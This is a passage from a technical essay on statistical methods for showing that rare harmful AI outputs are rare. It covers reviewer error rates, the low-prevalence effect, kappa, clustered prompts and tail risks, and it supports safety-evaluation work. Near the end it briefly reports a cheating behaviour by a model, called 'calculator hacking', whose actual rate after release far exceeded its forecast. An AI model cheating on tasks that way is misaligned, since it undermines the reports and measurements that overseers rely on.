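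The formula assumes no false alarms. At 99% specificity, reviewers would flag about 30 outputs in a sample of 2,995 even if none were harmful, so they would almost never see a sample without flags. Developers can have the flagged outputs re-examined, or they can plan for a certain number of false alarms. In *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, Green revisits the exact calculation for tests that make both kinds of error. If developers allow for false alarms, they would need about 103,000 judgments to have an 80% chance of certifying even a setting that never causes harm at a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, and they would have to know the specificity exactly.

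### When the error rates are estimates too

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, developers can give reviewers outputs whose correct labels are already known. Suppose m of these are harmful and r are harmless. The variance of the corrected harm rate, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give it, then has three parts:

[f(1 − f)/n + Se(1 − Se)·p²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)·(1 − p)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Reading more outputs from the setting reduces only the first part. The part for sensitivity contains p², so it is tiny when harm is rare. With 100 known harmful outputs, it contributes a standard error of 0.00005. The part for specificity contains (1 − p)², which is almost 1. With 1,000 known harmless outputs, it contributes a standard error of 0.004, four times the harm rate of the top 1% setting. The total standard error can't fall below that without more known harmless outputs, and lowering this minimum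 to 0.00025 would take about 250,000 of them.

Re-examination lowers the floor, but developers still have to show that it works as well as they hope. By the rule of three, they need about 30,000 outputs known to be harmless, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that specificity is at least 99.99%.

Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos, in *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters*, show how much uncertainty about a test's accuracy can matter. They consider a condition that affects less than 10% of people and a test with sensitivity and specificity of exactly 90%. A sample of 1,473 is enough for an interval 4 percentage points wide to have, on average, a 95% chance of containing the true rate. If researchers know only that sensitivity and specificity are each between 90% and 100%, that chance falls to 62%, even though the test is better on average. In some cases, even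 an infinite sample can't reach the target.

It can therefore be worth using part of a fixed budget to check the reviewers. In *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen*, Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022) worked out how to divide 1,000 tests between a survey and laboratory checks of the test itself. For a disease that affects 15% of people, they found that about a third should go to the checks, with at least twice as many used to measure specificity as sensitivity. They also recommend giving priority to specificity when a disease is rare, and harmful outputs are far rarer than the disease in their example.

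### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic was about uncertainty in an antibody test's specificity. In April 2020, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues reported in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* that 50 of 3,330 residents recruited through Facebook, or 1.5%, had tested positive for antibodies. After adjusting for the test's errors and for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, they estimated that between 2.49% and 4.16% of residents had been infected. That was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and it implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected.

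The estimate used a specificity of 99.5% (95% confidence interval 98.3% to 99.9%), because the test had correctly cleared 399 of 401 known negative samples. At a specificity of 98.5%, false positives alone would account for all 50 positive results. *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bennett and Steyvers, 2020) used the lower limit from the manufacturer's data, 98.1%, and calculated that 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 63 positives. Its joint estimate of the infection rate and the test's error rates put the infection rate between 0.27% and 1.72%, before any adjustment for the county's population. Gelman and Carpenter's interval was 0 to 1.8%.

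Testing more residents would not have resolved the uncertainty. By the variance formula, uncertainty about specificity contributed a standard error of about 0.42 percentage points, and the limited size of the survey contributed about 0.25. Even a million volunteers would have lowered the total standard error only from 0.49 to 0.42.

More data on known negatives narrowed the interval. The survey team collected results for 3,324 such samples, of which 3,308 tested negative. In *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the survey, reanalysed the same 50 positives. Their interval for the unadjusted infection rate was 0 to 2.06% with 371 known negatives and 0.68% to 1.87% with 3,324, so the larger sample ruled out zero. The final version of the survey, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in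 Santa Clara County, California* (2021), gives a rate of 1.2% without the population adjustment and 2.8% (interval 1.3% to 4.2%) with it.

Part of the disagreement remained because the 3,324 samples came from 13 studies with different results. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists one study in which all 1,102 negative samples tested negative and another in which 146 of 150 did. Gelman and Carpenter argue that such results are inconsistent with a single specificity. When they allowed specificity to vary between studies, their interval was 0.1% to 2.1%. Cai and colleagues reply that most of the supposed false positives were probably real infections, because those samples were collected during the pandemic. Both points apply to checks on reviewers. A reviewer's specificity on one kind of output may not hold for another, and some outputs that developers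 labelled harmless may be harmful.

### When errors differ between the arms

A comparison of two settings can avoid the floor if reviewers make mistakes at the same rates in both arms. Subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives

f₂ − f₁ = (Se + Sp − 1)·(p₂ − p₁).

The false alarms cancel, and the true difference shrinks by a constant factor, 0.79 in the running example. If the harm rates are equal, so are the flagged rates, and a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* describes the same pattern for errors in recording what people were exposed to. On average, these errors reduce power without creating extra false positives.

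Low power still makes a significant result less trustworthy. If half of all setting changes doubled the harm rate and the other half had no effect, about 6% of significant results would be wrong at 80% power. With these reviewers, 37,000 judgments per arm provide 13% power, and about 28% of significant results would be wrong.

Reviewer error rates that are equal across the two settings are more dangerous in a non-inferiority test, because they make the looser setting look closer to the stricter one than it is. A margin of 0.0005 in harm rates corresponds to 0.000395 in flagged rates. A ratio margin fails completely if developers apply it to flagged rates. The top 1% setting would easily pass a rule that allows the flagged rate to double, because its flagged rate is only 3.8% higher even though its harm rate has doubled.

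Reviewers' errors bias the comparison if they differ between the arms, and when harm is rare, a very small difference can produce a false result. Suppose both settings have a harm rate of 0.0005, but specificity is 99% for the top 2% and 98.96% for the top 1%. The flagged rates are then 1.040% and 1.079%, the same as if harm had doubled at the top 1%. With 830,000 judgments per arm, the test would detect this false difference about 80% of the time, and a larger sample would detect it more often. Misses can also hide a real difference. If harm did double at the top 1%, but reviewers caught only 40% of harmful outputs there and 80% at the top 2%, the flagged rates would not show the doubling.

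Such differences are plausible because outputs from the top 1% score higher and may look more polished. Reviewers may also be more suspicious if they know an output came from the looser setting. Developers can prevent that by mixing the two arms and hiding the source of each output. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* describes a similar arrangement in which central assessors watch a patient's endoscopy video without seeing any other clinical information. Hiding the source does not help if reviewers make different mistakes because of the outputs themselves.

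In that case, developers need separate error rates for each arm. *Assessing the robustness of meta-analyses to variability in the frequency and timing*, which corrects studies of delirium after surgery for missed cases, warns that applying one correction to both groups can distort or even reverse an effect. But with separate corrections, the false alarms no longer cancel, so the floor returns. At 99% specificity, detecting the doubling would take about 780,000 known harmless outputs from each arm, even with unlimited judgments of the settings themselves.

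Re-examining flagged outputs makes the comparison much less sensitive to differences in false-alarm rates between the arms. At 99% specificity, a 4% relative increase in one arm's false-alarm rate would look like a doubling of harm. At 99.99%, that rate would have to be five times as high as in the other arm to have the same effect.

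## How reliable are reviewers when harms are rare or disputed?

The calculations so far treat a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but both can change with how often the reviewer sees harm. Two careful reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harm.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in a simulated baggage check. Chen and Howe report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) that the share of targets people missed roughly quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

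Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether people miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one or because they become worse at telling targets from everything else. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence (1.80 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to distinguish targets did not reliably change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were no less prone than novices to the shift towards demanding more evidence. Immediate feedback after every answer increased the shift by 0.97 standard deviations.

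The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Most of the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials. Few studies used rates below 1%, so the rates in the running example are mostly untested.

A reviewer who sets a stricter threshold for calling an output harmful misses more harms but raises fewer false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises the threshold by half a standard deviation of the evidence. In the standard model, where the evidence for harmless and harmful outputs follows two normal curves, sensitivity falls to 63% and specificity rises to 99.8%. A sample with no flagged outputs is then weaker evidence that harms are rare, but comparing the two conservatism settings takes fewer judgments, because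 false alarms obscure the difference more than misses do when harms are rare.

Adding reviewers does not always reduce misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. A majority vote helps only if each person is right more than half the time. If three people each have an independent 49% chance of catching a target, their majority catches it 48.5% of the time.

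### When a rare category widens

Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect in 2018. Their participants sorted items one at a time, without feedback, and the items varied along a continuous scale. As one category became rarer, participants began to include items in it that they had previously excluded.

Caruso and colleagues describe later experiments in which people who sorted items without feedback widened the rare category, while people who received feedback narrowed it. People who get feedback keep learning that "nothing here" was the right answer, so they come to expect nothing. A long run of negative answers without feedback may make people doubt that they would recognise the target.

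People widen a category less often in search tasks. When researchers withheld feedback from people looking for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, the bias towards answering "nothing here" disappeared, but people did not reliably widen the category. Other search experiments still find a weaker low-prevalence effect without feedback.

Many harms from AI outputs are a matter of degree, and reviewers usually get no feedback because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Both conditions make widening more likely. After thousands of harmless outputs, reviewers might start to flag mildly careless answers they would have passed on the first day. If the reviewer in the example lowers the threshold by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the extra false alarms amount to 3 in 1,000 outputs, three times the harm rate of the top 1% setting.

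### Why reviewers should not know the setting

Either effect can distort a comparison of settings, because the safer one produces fewer harms. If reviewers read the two settings' outputs separately and demand more evidence of harm in the safer one, they miss more of its harms and raise fewer false alarms, so the measured gap is larger than the true one. If their idea of harm widens for the safer setting, the measured gap shrinks or reverses. At 99% specificity, a difference in threshold of just 0.015 standard deviations can make one of two equally harmful settings look twice as harmful as the other.

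Reviewers are unlikely to notice from reading alone that one arm has a harmful output in every 1,000 and the other has one in every 2,000. Their expectations are probably a greater danger to the reliability of their judgments. The students who sorted blood cells received no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but the researchers told them before each block what share of the cells was cancerous. That may have been enough to change their threshold for calling a cell cancerous.

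Developers should therefore shuffle the outputs from both arms into one stream and hide any sign of where each came from, including its proxy score. All reviewers then see the same mixture, and any drift in their thresholds during the day affects both arms. Some studies of AI outputs already hide this kind of information. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, did not tell their 17 annotators which model had written a response or let people rate responses to their own prompts. *DANGERLENS* (2026) hid the model's size, the run and the score from an automatic judge.

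Each reviewer should also read an equal number of responses from each arm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled the same 1,050 AI responses. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. If each person had instead read a different arm, the harm rate would have appeared 56% higher in one arm even if the responses were identical, and the difference would have been highly significant on an ordinary test. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also finds that assigning each batch to a different group of raters adds variance.

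### Planting known harms

Developers can make harm seem less rare to reviewers by planting outputs they already know are harmful. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software inserts images of weapons into scans of travellers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted an inserted image.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea in four experiments. Students searched for a T among Ls, or for either a T or an O among similar letters, and each real target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, and usually pointed it out afterwards. In every experiment, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. In the last experiment, with 81 participants, the share of real targets found rose from 68.7%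 to 74.4%.

Planting targets mainly helped students find targets like the planted ones. When all the planted targets were one letter, students became no better at finding the other. In the last experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter, and detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not statistically significant. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. If the same holds for text, planting insults would do little to help reviewers find dangerous medical advice.

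Planting targets helped even without feedback, apparently because it made targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback on the planted targets, so that people see the ones they missed. This feedback should not cause the usual bias, since it covers only trials that contain a target.

Planting targets is less useful when they are hard to recognise. Chen and Howe compared two ways to screen simulated mammograms. In one, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and enough targets were planted to raise the share of images containing them from 4% to 44%. When the targets resembled the background, planting increased detection but almost tripled false alarms, and people were no better at telling targets from the background. Only 14 people did the initial screening, so the estimates are rough. But harmful outputs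 can also closely resemble harmless ones, so developers who plant them should expect more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues ran a larger test with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. People received feedback on the one third of images that had known answers. Among the rest, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the researchers increased the cancerous share of the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

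Another remedy was to ask people for a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers averaged nine answers per image and used the known images to correct for people's tendency to give low probabilities. When 20% of the known images were cancerous, this method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for a vote of nine yes-or-no answers. Its false-alarm rate was about 3%, which is tolerable when one image in five is cancerous. If 1 in 1,000 outputs were harmful, the same rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every harmful output.

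Developers would have to plant about 1,500 harmful outputs in a review of 74,000 outputs to bring the share of harmful ones to 2%, and about 8,200 to bring it to 10%. They must exclude the planted outputs when they calculate the harm rate, but they can use them to estimate reviewers' sensitivity under the conditions of the review. A separate test in which half the outputs are harmful would probably overstate that sensitivity.

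Choosing reviewers carefully may also help. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, describe an earlier study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study of 141 people, accuracy on rare targets correlated at 0.67 with accuracy on a short test in which half the trials had targets. Developers might therefore be able to select reviewers without first watching them read thousands of outputs.

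### Does this apply to people reading AI outputs?

Most of the evidence on rare targets comes from visual search, and much of it from students looking for letters. Reading may be different, because someone who reads a short answer from beginning to end cannot miss a harmful sentence by skipping it. Reviewing a log of several hours of an agent's work is more like visual search, since reviewers may skim the log and stop early.

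Studies show that people miss many errors in AI outputs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

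These studies suggest that a sensitivity of 80% may be optimistic. If reviewers catch only 30% of harmful outputs and flag none in a sample of n, the upper bound on the harm rate is 10/n, instead of the 3/n that would apply if they caught every one. The studies did not test whether people miss more errors when errors are rarer, so they are not evidence of a low-prevalence effect in text.

### Why kappa misleads when harm is rare

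Two reviewers can agree most of the time simply because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people in the study by Mishra and colleagues agreed on 92.6% of responses, with a kappa of 0.66. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts who marked the harmful steps in an agent's work reached 0.82 on a version of kappa for several raters. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 0.55 for prompts chosen because a safety classifier had misclassified similar ones.

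These figures are hard to compare, because kappa depends on how common harm is as well as on the reviewers. For two reviewers with the same error rates who make mistakes independently, it is

κ = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [f(1 − f)],

where p is the harm rate and f is the share of outputs that each reviewer flags. The table uses 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity throughout.

| Harm rate | Observed agreement | Kappa |
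|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83.0% | 0.65 |
| 1 in 10 | 95.0% | 0.69 |
| 1 in 100 | 97.7% | 0.35 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.0% | 0.06 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 98.0% | 0.03 |

At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the reviewers agree 98.0% of the time, but two people who flagged the same number of outputs at random would agree 97.9% of the time. Kappa is therefore low, which correctly reflects how little a single flag means, because when one reviewer flags an output, the other also flags it only about 7% of the time. But the same two reviewers would have a kappa of 0.69 if one output in ten were harmful, so the low kappa doesn't show that they are incompetent. For the same reason, a lower kappa in the safer arm doesn't mean that reviewers were less careful there.

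Van Doren and Ford's results may show the same pattern. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, was about 0.80 overall but notably lower for the model with the fewest harmful responses. They attribute the lower value to the model's frequent refusals, not to real disagreement about harm.

Some researchers report a prevalence-adjusted kappa instead, which was 0.85 for the two people in the study by Mishra and colleagues. For yes-or-no labels, this is twice the observed agreement minus 1, so it is no better for rare harms. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, both the reviewers in the table and the two people who flagged at random would score 0.96.

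Publishing the counts is more informative than publishing only the agreement rate. The figures from Mishra and colleagues imply that both people flagged 93 responses and only one flagged another 78, so they disagreed on nearly half of the flagged responses despite agreeing on 92.6% overall. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) also finds most of the disagreement among flagged outputs. Three people each rejected between 7% and 20% of an AI judge's "unsafe" labels, but at most 4% of its "safe" ones.

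### Mistakes and real differences over harm

Reviewers can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each labelled. For each person, they fitted simple rules that predicted the person's labels from a conversation's content, then compared those rules with rules fitted to experts' labels.

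Some raters marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the reply. Better training can correct that mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user. The instructions did not say whether that was acceptable, so the developers needed to clarify them. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly moved on, younger raters were more likely than older ones to call the reply unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying an instruction often means choosing between conflicting views like these.

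Expertise does not necessarily settle these differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. Agreement on each criterion ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and was lowest for responses about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but different priorities, such as immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which random mistakes would not explain, though three people are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

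If reviewers define harm differently, the measured harm rate depends on how developers combine their labels. Suppose everyone considers 1 output in 1,000 harmful, and a quarter of reviewers would also object to another 4 in 1,000. With three reviewers per output and no mistakes, the measured rate is 1.6 in 1,000 if a majority decides and 3.3 in 1,000 if one objection is enough. With a tolerance of 2 in 1,000, a setting could pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Developers should choose the rule before the review and report disputed outputs separately from those that everyone considers harmful.

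Earlier research summarised in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that people's moral values and rating habits predict their safety labels better than their demographic group does. A panel balanced by age and gender may therefore still leave out important views.

### One reviewer per output or several?

Research on annotation mostly supports having one person rate each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating n documents once gives more stable results than rating half as many twice. In simulations for *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels over more items was better at all 15 budgets tested.

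There is a simple reason for this when developers average the labels. For the same total number of judgments, using k reviewers per output multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by

1 + (k − 1)κ.

If the total number of judgments is fixed and kappa is 0.66, using three reviewers per output makes the variance 2.3 times as high as using one. However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that some measures benefit more from extra raters and others from extra items. For example, several reviewers per output help show how divided people are.

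They also help remove false alarms if developers combine the labels by vote instead of averaging them. The table gives the number of judgments per arm needed to detect the doubling in the running example with 80% power, assuming independent reviewers with 80% sensitivity.

| Plan | 99% specificity | No false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per output | 830,000 | 46,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must flag | 140,000 | 116,000 |
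| Three reviewers, majority decides | 179,000 | 124,000 |

When reviewers sometimes flag harmless outputs, assigning two reviewers to each output takes about a sixth as many judgments as assigning one, and re-examining only the flagged outputs roughly halves that number. If reviewers never raise false alarms, using one reviewer per output takes the fewest judgments.

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, but Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one person misses a rare target, a second tends to miss it too. Developers can measure this by giving the same planted harms to several reviewers. Having two people read the same small random sample would not be enough. In *DANGERLENS*, two people rated the same 100 outputs, but a sample of that size from the top 1% setting would have only about a 10% chance of containing any harm.

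## What can a large, clean sample still miss?

Even if reviewers never make a mistake, the rule of three applies only to independent outputs from the kind of use developers care about. It also estimates an upper limit on how often harm occurs, but doesn't measure how severe it is. Reading more outputs solves some of these problems but not others.

### Many outputs from few prompts

Developers often sample several outputs from each prompt, or write many prompts from one template. These outputs tend to be harmful or harmless together, so each one adds less information than an output from a new prompt would. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measures the loss with the design effect, which Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. With m outputs per prompt, it is

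1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. When harm is rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second output from a prompt is harmful if the first one was.

The effective sample size is the number of outputs divided by the design effect. In Kaur's example, m = 25 and ρ = 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. This leaves about 29% of the nominal sample, so 3,000 outputs count as about 880. Real correlations can be higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, ρ was 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so 2,400 answers counted as 407.

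The correlation, ρ, has to be between harmful-or-harmless labels, not between the scores behind them. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives an example with 11,873 questions about short texts, each with a score from a language model. Scores for questions about the same paragraph were almost uncorrelated (−0.003), but a label marking the top 10% of scores had a correlation of 0.064. Developers who estimate ρ from an AI judge's numerical scores could therefore miss dependence between the labels.

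The effective sample size describes the variance of an estimate, so it is only a rough guide to what a clean sample shows. A beta-binomial model is better because it gives each prompt its own harm probability and calculates the chance of a clean sample directly. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, ρ is 0.1 and reviewers read 25 outputs from each of 120 prompts, the chance that they find no harm is 23% under this model, compared with 5% for 3,000 independent outputs. Treating the sample as 880 independent outputs overstates that chance, at 41%. Kaur adds that the Clopper-Pearson limit requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size does not meet that requirement.

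| Outputs per prompt (ρ = 0.1) | Design effect | Chance that 3,000 outputs are clean at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 | Clean outputs needed for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 8% | 3,600 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 23% | 6,075 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 50% | 13,100 |

Developers can't estimate ρ from a clean sample because it contains no harmful outputs, so they must assume a value or take one from an earlier review. A more cautious approach is to count prompts instead of outputs. If the prompts are independent, 120 clean prompts support an upper bound of about 2.5%, whatever ρ is.

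More judgments solve this problem if each comes from a new prompt, but help much less if they come from the same prompts. To compare two settings, developers can also run both on the same prompts, so that differences between prompts affect both equally. *Who Gets Named* compares models this way.

Published results do not always make clear which unit they count. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompt is the unit, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. Anthropic did report that one of them produced a harmful response about half the time, which suggests that responses to the same prompt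 are strongly correlated. The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses, but readers cannot calculate it from the card.

### Harm concentrated in a few prompts

Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts leads to a harmful output half the time, and no other prompt does. The harm rate is 0.0005, the same as for the top 2% setting. If reviewers read one output from each of 3,000 prompts, they have a 22% chance of finding no harm. If they read 25 outputs from each of 120 prompts, the chance is 89%, because the sample will probably include none of the dangerous prompts. Even an accurate overall harm rate would not show that anyone who enters one of these prompts has a 50% chance of getting a harmful output.

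Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through a small Gemma model, first with 5 outputs per prompt and then with 150. The share of unsafe outputs was 0.63% both times, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe output rose from 84 to 290. Some of the additional prompts may be false alarms, because an automatic judge labelled the outputs and its labels matched a human's on only 80% of the 200 responses checked. Labelling 150 outputs per prompt instead of 5 also gave it more chances to mark a safe output as unsafe.

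Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests. When one Llama model answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. A clean result for one wording is also weak evidence about another. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the same model's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for one paraphrase.

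*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from engineers who test electronics under heat and vibration to make faults appear sooner. The adapted method repeats the same prompt many times and varies conditions such as temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. Broadwater applied it to four models and 90 prompts. With three outputs per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had similar safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978. With 100 outputs per prompt, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%.

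Broadwater attributes this contrast to the deeper sampling, but taking more samples does not consistently raise or lower an average. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the contrast, since the safety score gives half credit to replies that do not clearly refuse, while the failure rate counts them as full failures. The better-supported finding is that every model had fewer failure-free prompts after repeated sampling.

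Another measure is the number of outputs a prompt takes to produce its first unsafe one. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) call this the time to unsafe sampling in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. If each output is independently unsafe with probability p, the average is 1/p. For a prompt with a one-in-a-million risk per output, a test that stops after 10 outputs will almost never produce an unsafe one. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while most patients are still alive, so Davidov and colleagues adapted methods from survival analysis.

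For each prompt, the method predicts the minimum number of outputs it will take to get an unsafe one, and it aims for that minimum to hold for about 90% of prompts. It came close to that target in an experiment with about 30 million outputs from a small Llama model, labelled by a toxicity classifier. The guarantee is an average over all prompts, so it may not hold for the prompts that look safest, and it can fail if users start asking different things.

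In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a set of test queries to predict how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set was to produce a harmful output. They estimated this probability for each test query, fitted a trend to the ten highest estimates, and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of their experiments used probabilities that a computer can calculate for a fixed piece of text. Human reviewers would have to read many outputs per query to estimate such probabilities.

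With a fixed number of judgments, developers have to choose between reading more outputs per prompt, which helps them find the dangerous prompts, and reading outputs from more prompts, which gives a better estimate of the harm rate.

### Prompts that differ from real use

A clean sample limits the harm rate only for the distribution of prompts it came from. Suppose reviewers find no harm in 2,995 outputs, but 1% of real requests are of a kind that the test left out. In the worst case, every output for those requests is harmful, and the harm rate could be as high as

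0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%.

Reading more outputs from the same source lowers only the first term. But if developers can show that no kind of request is more than c times as common in real use as in the test, the harm rate in real use is at most c times the bound from the sample.

The benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench do not represent ordinary use. Kaur compared their prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A measure based on a neural network gave 0.19 and 0.055.

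The benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, but the comparison does not show how well they do. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. Low similarity also does not show whether the harm rate in real use is higher or lower than in the benchmarks.

The obvious remedy is to sample from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before releasing a model. The company takes conversations with an earlier model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

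The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a type of cheating the company calls calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast would have met a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, but the actual rate was 3.5 times that limit. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment, including the model's tools, did not match the real one. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they usually did better when a rate changed by at least half.

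A factor-of-two error is as large as the difference between the settings in the running example. Some of the error may cancel if developers run both settings through the same simulation. The method also covers only a single reply, so it can miss harm that develops over a longer conversation.

### Rare harms with very large losses

The rule of three can limit the expected loss per output only if developers know the largest loss L that one output could cause. With n clean judgments, they can be 95% confident that

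expected loss per output ≤ (3/n) × L.

This limit is useful if the worst possible harm is small, but it becomes useless long before the harm is catastrophic.

| Largest possible loss | Limit on expected loss per output after 3,000 clean judgments | Clean judgments needed to lower the limit to $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | 300 |
| $10,000 | $10 | 30,000 |
| $1 million | $1,000 | 3 million |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 3 billion |

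If the possible loss has no upper limit, a clean sample of any size gives no limit on the expected loss.

Harms that are unlikely to appear in the sample can account for most of the loss. Suppose that 1 output in 2,000 does $100 of damage and 1 in 10 million does $1 billion. The common harm costs an average of 5 cents per output, and the rare one costs $100. A sample of 3,000 outputs has a 99.97% chance of containing no example of the rare harm, but a widely used system could still cause it regularly. As Angell and colleagues point out, a one-in-a-million harm occurs about once a day if the system answers a million queries a day.

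In Kaur's calculation, treating an unsafe release as 1 million times as bad as a delay, instead of 100 times, only triples the number of clean judgments needed in the running example, from 9,204 to about 27,600. The increase is small because the calculation still compares harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The extra judgments make developers more certain about those rates, but provide no evidence about a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million outputs.

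When reviewers find harms, recording how serious each one is makes comparisons more informative. In Broadwater's results, most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, while most of Gemma's were replies that did not clearly refuse. Gemma had 2.5 times as many failures as GPT-OSS-20B but 4.2 times as many outputs with harmful content. A clean sample has no harms to grade, so developers need other evidence about the worst cases, such as targeted attempts to cause them or limits on what the system can do.

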